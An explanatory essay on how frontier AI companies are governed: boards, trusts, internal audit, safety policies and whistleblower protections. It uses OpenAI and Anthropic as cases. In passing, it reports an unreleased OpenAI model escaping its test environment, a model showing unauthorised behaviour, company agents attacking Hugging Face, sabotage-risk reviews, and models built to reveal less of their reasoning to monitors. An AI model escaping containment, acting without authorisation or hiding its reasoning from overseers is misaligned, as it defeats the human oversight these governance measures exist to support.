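In *Managing for Motivation as Public Performance Improvement Strategy in Education*, Honig (2022) argues that governments monitor their staff too much. He contrasts managing people through monitoring, rewards and penalties with helping them use their own judgement. The second approach suits people who care about their organisation's mission, and he argues that it also makes them care more and stay longer.

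His broadest evidence comes from surveys of civil servants in five countries, with more than four million responses. Those who felt their managers supported them and gave them freedom were more committed to the mission, and within the same agency, this commitment rose and fell over time with how employees rated their managers. This is only a correlation, and people who like their jobs may describe their managers more kindly. In Nigeria and Ghana, officials with more autonomy finished more of their projects, while those under more monitoring and incentives finished fewer. But managers may monitor more closely where work is already going badly.

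Two randomised trials in Pakistan are more persuasive. In one, some government health workers received money for making more home visits, while others watched a video about their service's mission and discussed it once a month for three months. The paid workers made the most visits, but children's health improved more in the other group, whose workers did better check-ups and taught parents more about preventing disease.

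In the other trial, officials who bought stationery and similar goods got either more freedom and less paperwork, or a bonus of up to two months' salary for getting good value. Freedom cut the prices they paid by 9%, while the bonus had no detectable effect. Honig had expected the bonus to do better, because prices are easy to check and officials can take bribes from suppliers. The researchers who ran the trial thought freedom worked partly because it moved power from supervisors to front-line staff, who were less corrupt.

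This makes a better case for freeing safety researchers from their managers than for freeing a chief executive from the board. Honig accepts that less monitoring leaves more room for abuse and fraud, and that his approach can lower performance where staff do not care about the mission and cannot be brought to care. He thinks monitoring works well for tasks that are easy to check accurately.

The share of opportunists needed to justify control depends on how strongly they and well-meaning executives react to it. Suppose well-meaning executives act well 95% of the time when left alone but 85% under control, because they resent it, while opportunists act well 20% of the time when left alone and 80% under control. Control then does more good than harm if the chance of having an opportunist is above one in seven. A board would therefore need to be about 86% sure that its chief executive means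 well before leaving the executive alone became the better choice. It would need to be surer still if opportunists also do more damage than well-meaning executives when they misbehave.

Honig thinks tight control drives committed staff away. An aid agency manager told him that he would give his staff more freedom if he could first bring in the right people, but Honig thinks the freedom should come first. He and his colleagues studied social workers who had won scholarships for their commitment to protecting children in Detroit. When the job turned out to be mostly following procedures, the most committed were the most likely to leave.

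### Two ways to keep both benefits

In the 1990s, the philosopher Philip Pettit objected to institutions that treat everyone as Hume's knave. He thought that most people comply willingly, and that harsh penalties aimed at the worst of them may teach the rest to think like knaves. He would use screening before sanctions, both choosing suitable people and changing their options by removing tempting ones and adding better ones. Where sanctions are still necessary, he favored ones that willing people find reasonable, such as the good or bad opinion of their peers. He would reserve tougher penalties for the few who don't respond.

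Choosing suitable people requires some way to recognise them, and the available tests are weak. But a company can change people's options without knowing anything about their values, for example by ending bonuses for launches or setting up its systems so that no one person can release a model. Pettit also accepted that willing people start thinking about their own interests when something threatens them. A six-month delay that would cost a chief executive a fortune is such a threat, so the company needs to have the tougher penalties ready before the delay happens.

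Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators match their response to how a company behaves. A regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it moves to a warning, then to fines and criminal charges, and finally revokes the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes gentler again. Most companies should never face the harsh penalties, but all of them know the penalties exist. An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) supports the idea of holding a penalty in reserve. People returned the most money to an investor who could have threatened them with a fine but chose not to, and the least to one who made the threat.

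The regulator learns about a company from how the company responds, so it does not have to judge the company's motives in advance. But it has to detect breaches, which may depend on employees not being too afraid to report them. It must also deal with the same company repeatedly, and the company must believe that the regulator would use the harshest penalty. A government that relies on a company's models for defence may be unwilling to shut it down. Regulators can also become too friendly with the companies they persuade, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and be able to take companies to court.

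Pettit's design fails if screening doesn't catch trouble beforehand, while Ayres and Braithwaite's lets an opportunist commit a first breach and receive only a warning. A single breach at launch could be irreversible, so a regulator would have to start with the power to block launches and reserve persuasion for lesser matters, such as late paperwork.

### From pocket money to fortunes

Students in these games played for small sums, so losing some of their goodwill could easily outweigh the gain from imposing a minimum of 5 points. Bigger incentives often overcome the problem. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Unpaid students got about 28 right, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23, and those paid one or three shekels got more than 34. A chief executive might give up 1 million for the sake of conscience, but not 50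 million. If a launch would earn the executive 50 million, a board that blocks it loses little by offending that conscience, because it would not have stopped the launch anyway.

Larger sums do not always outweigh other motives, however. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss town whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. About 51% said yes. When the question included compensation of several thousand francs a year for each resident, only 25% did, and raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind. These were survey answers, and people may act differently when the money is real. But if an AI company paid its executives a large bonus for every delayed launch, some of them might stop thinking of caution as part of the job.

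The experiments are probably a better guide to the small decisions around a launch. A researcher who sees an odd result on a Friday evening can repeat the test or go home, and nobody will know which they chose, so a board has no chance to block the decision. The researcher has about as little at stake as the participants in the experiments did, even if the result turns out to matter a great deal.

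## Boards, internal audit and safety policies inside AI companies

A researcher who repeats a test and gets the same odd result still has to get it to somebody who can delay the launch. Someone collects the results, someone else may challenge the product team's explanation of them, and an executive decides whether to launch. The board may be able to stop a launch that the executive has approved, and it can usually remove the executive. These steps protect the public much better if different people control them. A chief executive who picks the testers and dominates the board may never have to answer for ignoring a warning.

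### OpenAI's route from the testers to the board

In 2024, OpenAI had a Preparedness Team that tested new models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. The team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024). The group decided which cases to send to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could veto their choice.

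The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership changed every year, and OpenAI's published framework did not protect the members or the testers from dismissal. Directors who wanted to check on the chief executive therefore depended on information from people he had chosen, which fails Madison's test. Caputo proposed that the board ratify the appointments and that members be protected from removal. He also wanted OpenAI to pay for the testers and the group from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth, so that opposing the chief executive would not threaten their livelihoods.

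It is unclear how much of this arrangement survives. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness Team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the business that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices in both organisations. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board meetings without a vote.

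OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give Kolter the right to attend those meetings and to see what the Group's directors learn about safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations when making decisions about them. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions, but he would not say whether the committee had ever done so.

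The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. Unlike many directors of large companies, he can probably judge a test result himself. He also advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but he will now stay out of all model evaluations there, so the government's evaluators will lose some of the expertise the committee has gained.

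The two boards consist largely of the same people. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also joined the Group's board. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid fragmented governance, and it promised that one of the shared directors would leave the Group's board within a year. If the Group's board approved a dangerous launch, most of the Foundation directors who could overrule that decision would have taken part in it.

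The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. It owned 26% of the Group after the restructuring, a share worth about $130 billion. If cancelling a launch had cut the Group's value by 10%, the Foundation would have lost about $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Even a director with no shares might consider that a legitimate reason to go ahead with the launch.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

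Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to keep the power to choose directors away from people who would profit from a launch. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust's share pays them nothing.

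NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to appoint enough directors willing to dismiss him, which may be harder than the word "majority" suggests.

In early October, Anthropic's board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) used the company's legal documents to work out who filled them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, held two seats elected by ordinary shareholders, and investors had chosen a third director. The Trust could fill the other four seats but had left one vacant. The chief executive decides ties, so if the Trust's three directors had voted to block a launch and the other three had voted for it, Dario Amodei could have gone ahead.

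The Trust could end that problem by filling the seat, but after the share sale it may need the founders' agreement to do so. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust would choose three directors alone and nominate a seventh director, but nobody could appoint or remove the seventh without the consent of the board's nominating committee. HeadTopics expects the founders to control that committee. HeadTopics is a weaker source than the filing, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) confirms that Daniela Amodei will sit on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board.

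The seven founders will also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use this share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone. The share carries no right to profits. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the share lets them keep control when they do.

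In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of a drug company and a former White House official. Such people may be very independent, but they will probably need someone at Anthropic to explain test results to them.

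Outsiders can't check how securely the Trust holds its powers, because its governing agreement is not public. According to loops, the agreement presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. The trustees also choose their own successors, so nobody outside the Trust chooses the people at the top of this chain.

### November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board tested its legal right to remove the chief executive on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No shareholder could outvote the board.

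Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and he came back. Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered to employ him and anyone who followed him. Other investors also pressed for his return. Many employees had expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the letter. Altman was back within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

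The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees work for his replacement. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company with few employees, while those who left built the same models for an employer with no such board. Employees' ability to leave may be the main practical limit on any board that oversees people whose skills are in high demand.

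These events are well established, but people still dispute whether Altman had misled the board. The directors gave no examples at the time. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

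In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of its screenshots came from one other executive, Mira Murati. Whether or not the accusation was true, the board relied heavily on material from two people who worked for Altman when it made its most important decision.

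The staff's motives are also unclear. They may have been loyal to Altman, worried about their shares, or unwilling to follow directors who would not explain themselves. A board that could show its employees that a test failure had been concealed might get much more support. Still, the episode probably made later threats of dismissal less believable. Caputo writes that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024. He concludes that a company needs protected safety staff as well as a strong board.

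The 2025 restructuring left the Foundation with the legal power the old board had used. It also gave investors and employees ordinary shares, which rise in value with the company. Employees can still leave, and they now have at least as much reason to resist a decision that would lower the value of their shares.

### Information that the chief executive does not control

A board with its own investigators inside the company is less likely to depend on a memo from one executive. In most large public companies, an internal audit team fills this role. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argued that AI companies should have one too. At the time, he found no public sign of such a team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

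Internal audit in this sense means a permanent team that assesses how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board. Senior managers see its findings but can't interfere with its work. Schuett starts from the principal–agent problem. Most directors work part-time and learn about risks from executives, who may play them down because a launch would help their careers. If the head of risk told the board that a model was safe enough to release, the head of internal audit would tell the board whether to believe this. The audit team might, for example, have found a flaw in the method behind that conclusion.

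The board would first approve a charter that sets out what the audit team may examine. Schuett thinks its audits should cover all the company's risk management, starting with the most severe risks. Auditors would read documents, attend meetings and interview staff, and they would tell the board if anyone refused them access. They could recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule and see whether anybody noticed. Outside reviewers would check the auditors' work every two or three years.

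In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) turned this proposal into a more detailed design that divides the work into three layers.

| Layer | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful outputs | Fast | Theft of the model |
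| Systems around the model | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, how warnings reach them, and whether the company follows its safety policy | Slowest | Whether the technical safeguards work |

For the Friday result, auditors of the model would ask whether the test was valid. Auditors of the surrounding systems would check that the computers had recorded the result. Auditors of governance would find out whether the result reached anyone who could stop the launch. A company that paid only for a governance audit could look well run and still be unsafe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had both written policies and lists of its risks in 2017 but failed to fix a known flaw that hackers then used.

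Internal audits are difficult to time at AI companies. Auditors in other industries usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. With yearly audits, roughly three models would be released between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. More frequent audits also take up time that safety staff are supposed to spend looking for problems.

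Finding the right people may be harder still. Schuett would start with a chief auditor and two full-time staff who understand both auditing and advanced AI, but he doubted that any candidate had all the qualities he listed. Experienced auditors from banks could learn about AI but might not grasp how high the stakes are. Engineers from the company's safety team would understand the systems but might have to audit safeguards they had designed, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a waiting period before they audit their own work. An outside firm would look more independent, but it would know less about how the company works and might also hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when needed.

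The auditors also need sensitive information, because an organisation chart and a safety policy show only what the company means to do. To find out what it does, they need interviews, incident records and sometimes the logs or the model itself. Each extra person with access makes the model slightly easier to steal, though secure rooms and time limits on access can reduce this risk. An auditor who can't see enough should tell the board and give a weaker opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a similar approach when it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. It relied mainly on interviews and written answers, and rated the strength of the evidence for each point.

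Schuett concedes that he has little evidence for the benefits he expects. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better fraud prevention and financial performance, but fraud is a more familiar problem than a model that hides its mistakes. He also accepts that an internal audit team would be expensive, would annoy people and might delay launches, although he counts some of that delay as a benefit. Gomez and colleagues add that outsiders may doubt whether internal auditors can judge their own company impartially.

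An internal audit team would have no power to stop a launch that the board wanted. It would have been more useful to OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the directors were willing to act but had little evidence they could show to anyone else.

### Policies that a company can rewrite

Frontier AI companies also publish safety policies, in which they commit themselves to certain tests and precautions. Such a policy tells directors and auditors what to check. It can also make it easier for an employee to object, since pointing to a broken rule takes less courage than questioning a chief executive's judgement. But the company wrote the policy and can change it, so a company that cares only about money will obey an expensive rule only if

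cost of rewriting the rule > cost of obeying it.

If a six-month pause would cost 5 billion, and changing the policy that requires it would cost 1 billion in resignations, lost customers and bad publicity, a company that weighs only costs will change the policy. Its promise to pause is therefore least reliable when a pause would be most expensive.

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. It dropped that promise in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

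Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Even *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which argues for much stronger controls on AI companies, accepts that a company pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. If that is right, the original promise was a mistake, and a well-meaning company might be right to drop it.

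Critics answered that this exception leaves Anthropic committed to very little. Competition at the frontier is usually close, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic could also have made the same argument about careless rivals in 2023, when it made the promise and keeping it required no sacrifice. Outsiders can't tell whether by 2026 the company had thought harder about the problem or had more to lose by keeping the promise.

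The procedure for changing the policy did not prevent this. Earlier versions required the board to approve any change after consulting the Trust. The directors may have found the argument convincing, but they were responsible for a company that would have borne all the losses from a pause. A rule would be harder to escape if changes took effect only after a year, or if the Trust had to consent to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract under which a duty to stop applies only once a set number of companies have signed. This would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone.

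Anthropic has told investors in a filing that its public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. This disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to complain if Anthropic does so, but doesn't oblige it to. Mowshowitz takes the filing as a sign that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

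### Decisions that stopped work

Companies sometimes pause training or hold back a model even when no promise requires it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, and a week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

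The Astra decision is the clearest public case of an internal warning keeping a finished model off the market. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI acted on concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers would pay for persistence, so OpenAI seems to have given up a commercial advantage.

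It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, while *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, an Israel National News article relaying a CNBC report, describes it as a decision not to release the model at all. OpenAI had introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said that more would follow soon. A company loses much less by holding back one model when it has others to sell. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, when another accident would have been especially embarrassing.

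The case shows that OpenAI's management can stop a launch, which counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But there is no sign that the board or the Safety and Security Committee had to overrule anyone. When the chief executive already agrees with the safety team, a launch can be stopped without testing any independent check. If the committee blocked a launch that Altman wanted, that would be stronger evidence that such checks work.

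### A test for claims of control

*Who Can Say No?* sets out a way to judge what companies publish about such powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to explain who inside it can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead. They accept an answer only if it contains four things:

- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or a job title is not enough
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
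- a number that somebody else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that the company has used, or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it has done neither.

OpenAI's published arrangements meet only part of this test, so they would fail it, because Rosenbacke and colleagues reject any answer that lacks one of the four elements. The arrangements have a date, as the present structure took effect in October 2025. OpenAI names Kolter as chair of the committee and Altman as chief executive, but in describing its structure it does not identify who makes the final decision to release a model. It also does not state how many releases the committee has reviewed, delayed or changed, and Kolter declined to give a number. The Astra decision counts as a stop that OpenAI has used, although Jain did not say who used it when explaining the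 decision.

The company could fix this fairly easily by naming the decision-maker and publishing a yearly count of challenged releases, which would reveal nothing about how its models work. The count would need care, because a company could collect trivial objections and accept them all. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A company that stops many launches may be vigilant, or it may be letting too many bad models get that far.

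They want each decision recorded before anyone acts on it, along with any objections and the decision-maker's replies. The public would see a summary without the names of objectors, who may need that protection. According to reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 who had written to its board and safety committees, but it denies that this was the reason.

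Naming one person also has a drawback, because someone who expects the blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like the safety lead who blocks a safe model to impress the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose reducing this risk by judging how the person decided rather than how things turned out, but they accept that this would not eliminate it. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies adopt their proposal.

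A company could pass the test and still be badly controlled. A chief executive could name himself as the owner of every release, publish accurate numbers and point to one minor product he once postponed. Outsiders would know whom to blame for a reckless launch, but nobody else in the company could stop it.

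## Employees who refuse, object or report

Even a chief executive whom nobody can overrule needs other people to train a model, test it and put it online. Any of them can refuse to do the work, object to it, or report it to somebody with the power to stop it. Their values matter because keeping quiet is nearly always easier. The company and the law matter too, because they largely determine what happens to people who speak up and whether speaking up changes anything.

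The employee's decision can be written much like Becker's condition for crime. Somebody who weighs the consequences will report a danger if

p × V > r × L,

where V is how much they care about preventing the harm, expressed in money, p is the chance that a report would prevent it, r is the chance of retaliation, and L is what retaliation would cost them. Suppose an employee has 2 million in company shares to lose, thinks retaliation is 50% likely, and gives a report a 5% chance of working. They will report only if preventing the harm is worth more than 20 million to them. If a good reporting system cuts the chance of retaliation to 10% and raises the chance of success to 50%, the figure falls to 400,000. The company will then hear from people who are only moderately public-spirited.

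People are poor judges of what they would do. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) told 149 students in Amsterdam about a distressing experiment on sensory deprivation, then asked them to write an enthusiastic message urging other students to take part. About 77% wrote it, 14% refused, and 9% reported the experiment to an ethics committee. When the researchers only described the situation to 138 other students, 65% predicted that they would report it and fewer than 4% that they would comply. Personality questionnaires barely distinguished those who reported from those who complied, so an AI company would struggle to identify future whistleblowers in job interviews.

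### Where a warning can fail

Employees first have to notice the problem, and a company can make this difficult by telling few people what it is doing. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* gives the example of a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately as part of its lobbying. The law would have made it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. Wiblin complains that the secrecy left insiders and outsiders with little chance to object. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

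An employee who notices something will usually tell a manager first. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring reached top executives, who put the release schedule first. A warning that goes no further can stay hidden for months. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter in which lawmakers said that OpenAI's reply of 31 August to a letter from a member of Congress did not mention those warnings. The public learned of them from a newspaper a month after that reply.

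The next step is the board, but the employee may be able to reach it only through the executives who rejected the warning, and going around them is risky. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of a leak. He says the company used this as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board, and that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recounts.

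Employees who give up on the board can go to a regulator, an outside safety group or a journalist. A regulator may have legal powers but no staff who understand the test result, and a safety group may have the expertise but no power to act. A journalist can embarrass the company but can't check much without documents, which the employee has usually promised to keep secret.

The company can then fix the problem, ignore it or punish the person who raised it. Punishment is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody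 could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former colleagues know it.

An employee can refuse to do the work without needing a board or regulator to act. But if an engineer refuses to switch off a monitoring system, the manager can ask another engineer. Refusing is most effective when few people can do the job or when many refuse together.

### Who exposes corporate misconduct

Despite these obstacles, employees expose a good deal of misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), which regulates financial markets. The media and industry regulators exposed about 13% each.

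Exposing fraud seems to have harmed the careers of most of these employees. Among those whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards helped to make up for this in healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

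These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. The same three economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden, and employees may have known about much of it.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found more direct evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. When US court rulings made rewards for exposing fraud against the government more attractive, employees filed more lawsuits. A larger share of the suits also ended in settlements, which suggests that the money did not simply attract hopeless claims. Making job loss less costly also encourages reporting. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers complained more to regulators about unsafe workplaces after their states raised unemployment benefits.

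Companies can gain from hearing complaints early. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees made through internal company systems. Firms with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and avoiding lawsuits, but the result is at least a reason not to treat a low number of reports as a good sign.

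The healthcare rewards are hard to copy in AI. An accountant who finds a fake invoice can prove that somebody broke the law, and the law sets a fine for the offence. A safety researcher may believe that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Colleagues can reasonably dispute that estimate, and the developer may have broken no law, in which case there is no fine from which to pay a 30% reward.

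### What the law protects

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million in shares at stake. The company backed down after press coverage. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law had offered him little protection.

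His refusal was also unusually good evidence of his values, but a company that depends on people like him to raise concerns will hear mostly from the few who can bear such a loss. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law.

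California has since passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US Congress is still considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
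|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| Reports | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
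| Recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | The company, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and the company |
| Main gaps | Contractors, most other staff, smaller dangers, the press and outside safety groups | Dangers that break no EU law, and probably most staff working outside the EU | The press and outside safety groups |

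SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It would not protect a researcher who reported that a model might help somebody poison 30 people, unless the company had also broken SB 53, perhaps by making a false statement about its safety testing. An engineer on a product team with the same concern might not count as a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law would protect a report that the company had broken the law.

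SB 53 does more to get reports from managers to the board. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. An executive can still play down a report to the directors, but will find it much harder to hide it from them.

The EU directive goes furthest on disclosure to the public. Workers can go to the press if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have good reason to see an imminent danger to the public. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the AI Act does not forbid every dangerous decision.

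Grassley's bill would protect more of the warnings that matter in AI, because a danger could qualify without being illegal or catastrophic. But Grassley's attempt to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026 did not succeed, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Coons's support suggests that some of them would be willing to take up the protections again.

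### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on keeping models' reasoning visible. Current models write out many of their steps before answering, and people can read them for signs of bad behaviour. In the summer, staff at several companies discussed new designs in which models would write out fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without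 company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile, the company had let METR investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation and complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

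On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team began looking for the source of the leak. It questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

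OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it never dismisses people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct". It has not published details, and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

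The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak says the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and had immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. It also said that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

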